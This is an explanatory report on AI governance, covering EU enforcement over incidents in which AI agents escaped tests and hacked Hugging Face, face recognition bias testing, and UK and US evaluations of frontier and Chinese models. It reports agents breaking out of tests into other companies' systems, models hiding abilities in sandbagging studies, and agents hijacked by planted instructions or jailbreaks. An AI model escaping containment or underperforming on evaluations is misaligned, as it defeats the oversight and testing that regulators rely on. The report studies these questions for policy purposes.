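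On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. AI Office staff reported on their first enforcement actions, and members discussed how to begin work on five subjects: testing methods, cyber risks, manipulation and other social risks, weapons, and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting includes no conclusions about OpenAI or Anthropic.

The Commission was by then preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the investigations might open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December, it had not opened either investigation. If it opens one and finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million,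 whichever is higher.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

A fine would face a serious legal objection, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the two cases as a test of how far the law extends. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, its drafters never foresaw agents breaking out of tests, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

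A Commission official told him anonymously in the same report that the AI Office would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison does not fit the law's wording very well, though it is easy to sympathise with. The exemption depends on whether a company has released its model, not on where the damage occurs. OpenAI did not choose to put its agents on Hugging Face's servers, so the Commission would have to argue that an accident can count as a release. A court might accept that argument, given the law's purpose, but a regulator would rather not base its first big case on it.

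The Commission may have a stronger argument against OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, one of the two models in the attack was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which developers were already comparing with rival products on a public leaderboard. If OpenAI was selling Sol in Europe, an exemption for work done before release would not obviously protect the company. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a different version of the model.

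Bloomberg's sources point to another approach, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's preamble says developers of models with systemic risk should manage those risks throughout a model's life. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code, which asks them to assess and contain risks before release. Breaking a commitment under the Code makes it harder for a company to say it complied with the Act, though it is not automatically a breach.

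The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic system, so it doesn't fit an escape well. A lawyer for the Commission could still argue that the test stopped being a laboratory test when the agents reached another company's servers.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act. This slightly weakens the objection, because OpenAI would not have needed to notify the EU if the Act did not apply, though a cautious company might do so anyway. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), the Belgian legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch also sits on the Scientific Panel, and the companies' lawyers have probably noticed that he published the article while the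 AI Office was still considering the case, though having an opinion on the law does not make him biased.

Virkkunen insists that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents (*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, The News International, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September that some lawyers have doubts. Google had just disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. After incidents at three leading developers in one summer, what happens before a model's release is no longer a marginal question.

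The EU's courts would make the final decision on any fine. If they agree with Scannell, the AI Office will have no authority over the stage at which all the known escapes took place. Legislators would have to amend the Act to change that, however good the panel's evidence. The law's scope seems a more immediate obstacle to the panel's influence than any doubt about the panel's science.

### Whether the AI Office can use the advice

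The unit that evaluates the most advanced models employed 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to The Next Web. In May, five MEPs from different parties had warned that the AI Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity" of its work. In the autumn, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described continuing complaints within the EU about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

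The panel has more members than the unit has staff, which helps with tasks that need specialist knowledge. The unit is too small to have a specialist in every field, from virology to server security, but it can now consult those on the panel. The Commission may also appoint panel members to test a model on its behalf, as long as this does not compromise their other work for the panel.

More advice makes other tasks harder. For each good question an expert proposes, an official has to read, check and perhaps contest the answer. Companies can put large legal teams on a case, and a mistake in procedure could give a court a reason to annul a fine. Panel members have other jobs and cannot do this work for the staff. In the first case, the AI Office was still assessing replies four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the hack.

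The panel is still useful despite the shortage, because a regulator with few staff has to choose its cases, and scientists can tell it which of 30 sets of answers deserves the closest look. But the panel's first contribution was a set of suggested questions, and the AI Office has taken longer to deal with the answers than the experts took to suggest the questions. If the Commission can afford either more experts or more case officers, but not both, more case officers would probably do more good at the moment.

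The AI Office and its outside testers also struggled during 2026 to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Benifei complained that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog". OpenAI notified the EU, but its notification may have come too late for him to hear of the attack that way first, or may never have reached Parliament. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse access for an evaluation, which should make future requests harder to delay.

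## How tests by government laboratories have shaped rules

Scientific assessments review existing research, whereas a public laboratory can test products directly. If it runs the same test on each product and publishes the results, regulators, manufacturers and campaigners can all argue from the same figures. Face recognition has the longest record of such tests in AI. British police forces have changed their face recognition settings because of these tests, although in one case they reversed the change a month later.

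### NIST's study of face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal laboratory, has tested face recognition software since about 2000. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured how the software's accuracy varied with people's sex, age, and race or country of birth. The study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from American police, visa, immigration and border records.

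Face recognition software turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software treats any score at or above it as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (matches between two different people) but causes more false negatives (failures to match two pictures of the same person).

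If the software at an airport gate turns away 50 of 10,000 travellers who present their own passports, its false negative rate is 0.5%. If it lets through one of 10,000 impostors who present other people's passports, its false positive rate is 0.01%. For a group whose false positive rate is 100 times as high, it would let through 100 of 10,000 impostors.

In NIST's results, false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. In the immigration photographs, false positives were most frequent for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least frequent for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter, but Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes. Most algorithms also produced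 two to five times as many false positives for women as for men.

Those figures come from one-to-one checks, like the one at the airport gate. Police usually search one face against a whole database, where a false positive can make an innocent person a suspect. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, quotes NIST's finding that such searches produced more false positives for African American women. A few developers' search algorithms, however, showed no detectable differences in false positives between groups. One of these, from the Japanese company NEC, was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested.

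NIST could measure these differences but could not tell legislators how large a difference to allow. Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any use of biometrics.

### How both sides used the figures

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in face analysis, called the NIST study "a comprehensive rebuttal" to claims that bias did not exist or had been solved, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. A month later, ITIF, a technology think tank, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same data. Its report *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) emphasised that the most accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* quoted the same word to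 cast doubt on "claims of inherent bias".

Both sides were quoting real results, since most of the algorithms treated groups differently but a few of the best did not. The effect on a citizen therefore depends on which algorithm the local police have bought. For this reason, Grother and colleagues refused to average across algorithms and told agencies to learn how their own software performs. Both sides accepted the study's measurements, though they continued to disagree. Campaigners at Privacy SOS wrote that the researchers "were rigorous", and the industry group called NIST's testing programme the most respected in the world.

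Washington State's legislature took up a bill on government use of face recognition weeks after the study appeared. In February 2020 a Senate committee proposed to clarify that the software must be independently tested for unfair differences between groups, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *Changes to facial recognition fails to bring relief for local government* (2020). The governor signed the bill in March, and it took effect in July 2021. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.050*, an agency that uses face recognition must require its supplier to let outsiders test the product for accuracy and for unfair differences by race, skin tone, sex, age or disability. If a test finds a material difference, the supplier has 90 days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce it.

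NIST's study probably helped this provision, but the idea was older. Microsoft had proposed a legal duty to allow independent tests in December 2018, a year before the study came out. The duty covers a gap in NIST's programme, which developers join voluntarily. Amazon, for example, was selling face recognition to police at the time and had not submitted its software.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the "upfront testing" in Washington's finished facial recognition law, according to Independent Institute's *Washington Passes Deficient Facial Recognition Bill*. But the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that nobody could enforce the law, as Knobbe Martens' *Washington State's Facial Recognition Law* reports.

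Since 2022, Virginia law has allowed police to use only facial recognition software that NIST has evaluated, with a true positive rate of at least 98% and "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. The 98% requirement limits false negatives, but the large demographic differences NIST found in 2019 were in false positives. The law limits those differences only by requiring them to be "minimal", which a supplier and a civil rights lawyer could interpret very differently.

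NIST has continued the tests. Its *FRTE Demographics* includes a table, last updated in March 2025, of how the error rates of one-to-one algorithms vary by age, sex and race.

### British police and the choice of threshold

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition, partly because the force had not properly checked whether the software was biased. Live systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. According to Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police both used NEC software and knew from NIST's tests that it performed well. But NIST had used still photographs, mostly of good quality, rather than video of a crowded street.

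The forces therefore commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. For *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), about 400 actors and police cadets walked through crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. NPL later ran the video against watchlists of different sizes. At a match threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the people it was looking for. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000.

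The software flagged nobody wrongly at thresholds of 0.64 and above. At 0.58 and below, it wrongly flagged significantly more Black people than white or Asian people. Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.6.

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police resumed live face recognition soon after the test results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments*. The Metropolitan Police set a minimum face-match threshold of 0.6 and raised it to 0.64 in July 2024. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and its officers must give a full rationale for going lower, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

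The UK government told a parliamentary committee that work by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) showed face recognition could "effectively eliminate bias" in the near future. This overstated the results, because at a match threshold of 0.6 the software had wrongly flagged only seven people, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference between groups. In a year of real use in London up to September 2025, it wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them Black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. This number is also small, and the result depends on where police put the cameras. None of the ten was arrested, and POST, Parliament's science and technology office, puts the false positive rate at 0.0003%.

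No national rule sets a threshold, so other forces can choose different ones. Essex Police used software from another company, Corsight, at a threshold of 55 on a different scale. The force paused deployments after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the data protection regulator. Two studies it had commissioned reached different conclusions about the bias. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that NPL tested Corsight's Apollo 4 software and found no statistically significant differences at thresholds of 55 or 63.

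### The national police database

The results were much worse for the software that every British force uses to search the Police National Database. Officers run about 25,000 searches a month, comparing pictures from sources such as CCTV with some 19 million photographs of people in custody. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives these results for the software, made by the German company Cognitec:

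| Person in the picture | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | Searches that found the right person, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The 5.5% figure combines very different rates for Black men (0.4%) and Black women (9.9%). If police searched for 1,000 Black women who were not in the database, about 99 of the searches would still produce at least one match. For 1,000 white people, the expected number is less than one. The person at risk is usually the one the software wrongly picks from the database, rather than the one in the picture. At a threshold of 0.9, no group had any false matches.

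Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order the next month, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. Police documents found by Wilding and Boffey (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*) show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

The forces had a practical argument against a strict threshold, which also loses correct matches. NPL mostly used clear photographs, and a blurred CCTV image of the right person would tend to score lower. But nobody outside the police and the Home Office could judge whether the leads were worth the errors, because the results stayed secret until December 2025. Ministers had known about the results since October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of parliamentary answers. The data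 protection regulator, the ICO, learned of them only days before publication, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called "disappointing".

The Home Office's main defence was that a trained operator and then an investigator must review every match and look for other evidence, as described in its *Summary* (2025). The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using the system. In November 2026 the inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a match was a lead, not evidence, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a few cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). POST links this kind of software to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

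A week before the inspectors reported, the government announced that it would legislate. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The announcement does not specify how large a difference between groups would fail the test. Forces will be able to start using a replacement algorithm in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the problem.

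### What the AI institutes can test

NIST also houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. This is harder than testing face recognition, where every pair of photographs has a correct answer and a laboratory can check millions of pairs. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so the US centre and the UK AI Security Institute concentrate on a few serious dangers. They test whether models can carry out cyberattacks or help people make biological and chemical weapons, and whether users can get around the safeguards. The UK institute also studies signs that people could lose control of a model.

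Both institutes depend on agreements with developers for access to models. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The institutes cannot require a developer to provide a particular version or allow a longer test, whereas the European Commission can now fine a developer that refuses access.

The institutes publish only part of what they find. In late 2024 they released joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The British institute has since described trends across more than 30 models, and the American centre has published evaluations of Chinese models. Other results go to the developer first, because a public description of a weakness would help attackers. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let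 an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to the model and could compare it with earlier ones because the institute had run the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a "step up" from previous ones.

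According to a summary by the blog AppSec Adventures, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

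Quinn reported in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an outside review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Regulators responded within weeks. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that the governor of the Bank of England asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, and that the company agreed. On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement to financial firms. According to the version published by the FCA, frontier models already exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cyber work,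 and they work faster and more cheaply.

The statement created no new legal requirements. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) explains that the statement signals how the authorities expect firms to apply existing rules on governance and resilience. RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* reports that they expect boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix vulnerabilities, check their suppliers and prepare for attacks. Banks already had a legal duty to withstand disruption, so the authorities could respond to new evidence without waiting for Parliament. The authorities also had Anthropic's own warnings, so the institute's evaluation was only one possible reason for the statement.

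### Why such results are hard to build rules on

Like official tests of frontier AI models, NIST's face recognition tests were voluntary, but developers had a commercial reason to take part because government buyers look at the results. Frontier developers gain less from official tests, because most of their customers do not ask for them and a bad result may attract a regulator's attention. The leading American companies have cooperated so far, but any company could undermine a rule that relied on the results by deciding to stop.

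As the 2026 International AI Safety Report noted, models can also recognise when they are being tested, which face recognition software cannot do. The British institute and its partners examined a related danger in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify them, partly because they convincingly imitated weaker models. Extra training on a single correct answer consistently revealed the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart.

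A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that knows it is being tested can hide an ability. Mythos could not have completed a 32-step attack without the necessary skills, so that result holds whether or not the model knew it was in a test. Regulators should be more careful with a low score, especially if they plan to exempt a model because of it.

Even a sound result can go out of date within weeks, before most legislatures can write a rule based on it. On 13 May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same simulated attack in six of ten attempts, twice as many as a month earlier. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

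Old test results also stay in use in face recognition, where change is slower. Biometric Update criticised POST's April 2026 briefing for relying on NIST results from 2020 to show how accuracy falls outside a testing environment. Washington's law is less prone to this problem because it contains no test scores. It requires suppliers to let outsiders test their current products, although the tests still need funding.

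## How states have split over AI evidence

American companies train most of the leading AI models, yet the US government has turned against the international bodies that review the evidence about them. China welcomes those bodies and wants them to focus on helping poorer countries. Governments have disagreed mainly about who should judge the evidence and who will benefit from the result, and have rarely disputed particular findings.

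### The vote on the UN panel

When the General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025, the United States let the resolution pass without a vote. It could have objected. According to the United Nations record, at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against that text.

The American position had hardened by 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the United States requested a recorded vote, in which the appointments were approved 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained and the other 72 UN members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the panel,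 as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the panel went well beyond what the UN was authorised or competent to do, and that the organisation should focus on areas such as peace and humanitarian aid. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

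The argument about authority is weak because the panel reviews research and may not recommend policies. The complaint about selection is stronger, since UN offices screened candidates for Guterres's list but did not publish their declarations of interests.

Two people on that list are American: Vipin Kumar, who studies data mining at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. They serve in a personal capacity, so they kept their seats even though the US government voted against the list.

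Ukraine's objection was much narrower. It joined an EU statement welcoming the panel but abstained because the list included Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate said Neznamov's links with Russian institutions, including a management post at a leading state-owned bank, could be a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without withholding support from the other 39.

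### What each government was objecting to

Governments can disagree about evidence in at least four ways, and better research will settle only one of them.

- **The facts.** The US government and the Chinese developer DeepSeek give different figures for how far DeepSeek's models trail American ones. More testing can narrow the gap between their estimates.
- **Who may assess them.** Ukraine accepted the panel's task but not one of its members.
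- **How much risk is acceptable.** In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Two weeks later in Geneva, the EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. Both men could accept the same estimate of a risk and still want different rules.
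- **Who gains.** China wants scientific assessment to help developing countries build their own AI. The United States wants to keep its lead.

Most of the reservations that governments recorded in February concerned the assessors or the gains.

| Speaker | Stated concern | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The UN is exceeding its mandate; authoritarian states may influence its work | Who may assess, and who gains |
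| Ukraine | The Russian nominee may have a conflict of interest | Who may assess |
| United Kingdom | The panel should agree on its procedures and publish them | Who may assess |
| China | Capacity-building should be a "core issue" for the panel | Who gains |
| Group of 77 and China | Developing countries need a fair part in governing AI | Who gains |
| Iran | Developing countries need a voice and impartial scientific guidance | Who gains, and who may assess |

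The United States belongs in both categories because its delegate also said AI would "determine economic and strategic competition". A government that sees AI this way has a reason to distrust any assessment its rivals can influence, even if the science is good.

The panel had not yet met in February, so governments had no findings to dispute. By July they had its preliminary report, but they still said little about the findings. The United States sent a working-level official to Geneva, the White House adviser Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment", according to Tanner and colleagues. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel and for capacity-building to be the focus. He also said that countries had a right to choose their own AI products and should not be forced to take sides, as Xinhua's *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言*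 (2026) reports. His last point was presumably aimed at American pressure on countries that buy Chinese models.

A presentation in Geneva gives some support to the American worry about influence. Song Haitao, one of two Chinese members of the panel, spoke about how to manage AI and make it reliable. 王 and 陈 (2026) write in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a report for the state news agency, that he described developing countries' lack of capacity to test and audit AI, then said that China was systematically building such capacity through the UN. The first point is close to the panel's own findings, but a scientist presenting a panel's work should leave praise for his government to its diplomats. However, this is one remark, and a state news agency had reasons to give it prominence.

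### The refusal to back the second Safety Report

The United States supported the first full International AI Safety Report, which listed the US Commerce Department as a participant. American officials commented on drafts of the second report, but the government declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out in February 2026. The second report's advisers came from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to Bengio and colleagues.

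Neither side has explained the decision. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's question about it, and Bengio said only that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The report did not depend on American support, and its writers had already received the American comments.

The decision may have had little to do with the report's content. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, and the UN vote came nine days after the report. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, spoke at the Delhi summit later in February of "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty".

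But the United States did endorse the Delhi declaration, so a general dislike of international bodies does not explain everything. Neither the declaration nor the report would have committed it to anything. The clearest difference is that the declaration was about AI's benefits, while the report described its dangers at length. The United States seems willing to sign international texts about AI when they are about growth. In September it also joined China and the rest of the G20 in a statement on innovation and skills, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

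### American tests of Chinese models

While it rejected the UN's assessments, the US government was producing its own evidence about its main rival. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese frontier models. That September CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

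- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.
- That model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, against 8% for the American models.
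- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A foreign reader could reasonably suspect a sales pitch, but a bank in Brazil would want to know about the hijacked agents no matter who ran the tests. The bank might care less about party narratives, which CAISI measured because the Action Plan asked about foreign influence. In a later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic.

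CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro had a more measured tone and a clearer method (CAISI, 2026). CAISI borrowed a technique from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the models' results and converted the abilities to a points scale. It then looked for the date when the best American model had been about as able as V4 Pro.

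The answer was about eight months earlier. V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

There are good reasons to take the result seriously. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the scores, ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check for errors. It also reported that V4 cost less to use than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that favoured China.

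The main weakness of CAISI's evaluation is that outsiders cannot repeat all of it. V4 did notably badly on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private. Secrecy stops developers from training on the answers, but a Chinese laboratory has to take the score on trust. CAISI's private test does not explain the whole gap, because V4 did just as badly on an independent foundation's abstract reasoning test, scoring 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%.

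DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag was not very different. CAISI wrote that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reported that DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, and found this broadly consistent with outside estimates of seven. The two sides' engineers therefore disagreed by two to five months, much less than Lutnick's language the year before would suggest.

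### The Kimi tests

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) joined CAISI to test the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to let anyone download the model.

One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Shen (2026) reported in Hong Kong, in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the 32-step network attack that AISI had earlier given to Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, roughly where Claude Opus 4.6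 had been in April, and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

The institutes called these results preliminary and said their overall score for Kimi K3 rested on a single benchmark. The simulated network also had no defenders. But the institutes reported that safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks.

Less than five months later, on 8 December, AISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a new set of simulated networks. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the result is more consistent with a lag of around six months than with parity. But Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, while anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and remove whatever safeguards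 it has.

Each result is more believable because AISI published both, and a government that wanted only to disparage Chinese models would have had no reason to publish the second.

These tests are also easier to check than most evidence that one rival produces about another, because the Chinese developers publish their models. A sceptic in any country can download the same model and rerun the public benchmarks. China's institutes cannot check the American results so easily, because the American models were run in the Kimi K3 tests with some of their safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help.

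The American accusation about how Chinese companies caught up is much harder to check. According to a commentary from Fudan University, a White House memorandum alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to train Chinese models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The two governments may therefore disagree mainly about whether the distillation was wrong, which benchmarks cannot settle, rather than whether it happened.

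### China's own assessments

Chinese institutions describe the dangers of AI in much the same terms as Western ones. A national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025, adding a principle about preventing loss of control. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a framework for managing frontier risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for dangers that no developer should accept. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models and found that none had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation.

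This overlaps heavily with the risks that companies must consider under the EU's Code of Practice. Chinese and European regulators could probably agree quickly on a list of tests, but they might find it harder to agree on what a company should do after failing one. Neither Chinese framework stopped Moonshot from releasing a model that refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. Participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing far more capable AI.

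China has also tried to organise testing abroad. In Geneva in July, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, with no Western and few African members. Some participants in the July meeting called it an "optics exercise", and doubted that Pax Silica, a rival American initiative on supply chains, offered much more.

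### Scientists who kept talking

Researchers from the two countries kept meeting while their governments argued, as American and Soviet scientists had during the Cold War. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao have joined colleagues from both sides. Meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

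The Singapore Consensus of 2025 was more modest and perhaps more useful. It sorted research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Its participants looked for work that rivals could share without giving up an advantage. For instance, a method for detecting when a model is hiding its abilities helps a Chinese laboratory without making an American one less competitive.

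The longest-running channel concerns security. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant, discussed the concerns both sides share about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks.

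The United States and China have now begun official talks on AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to them in Beijing in May 2026, and officials held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to meet again in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release.

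The unofficial talks probably made this easier, because people on both sides already knew the subject and one another. But they probably didn't cause it, since the summer's hacking incidents gave both governments a more urgent reason. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

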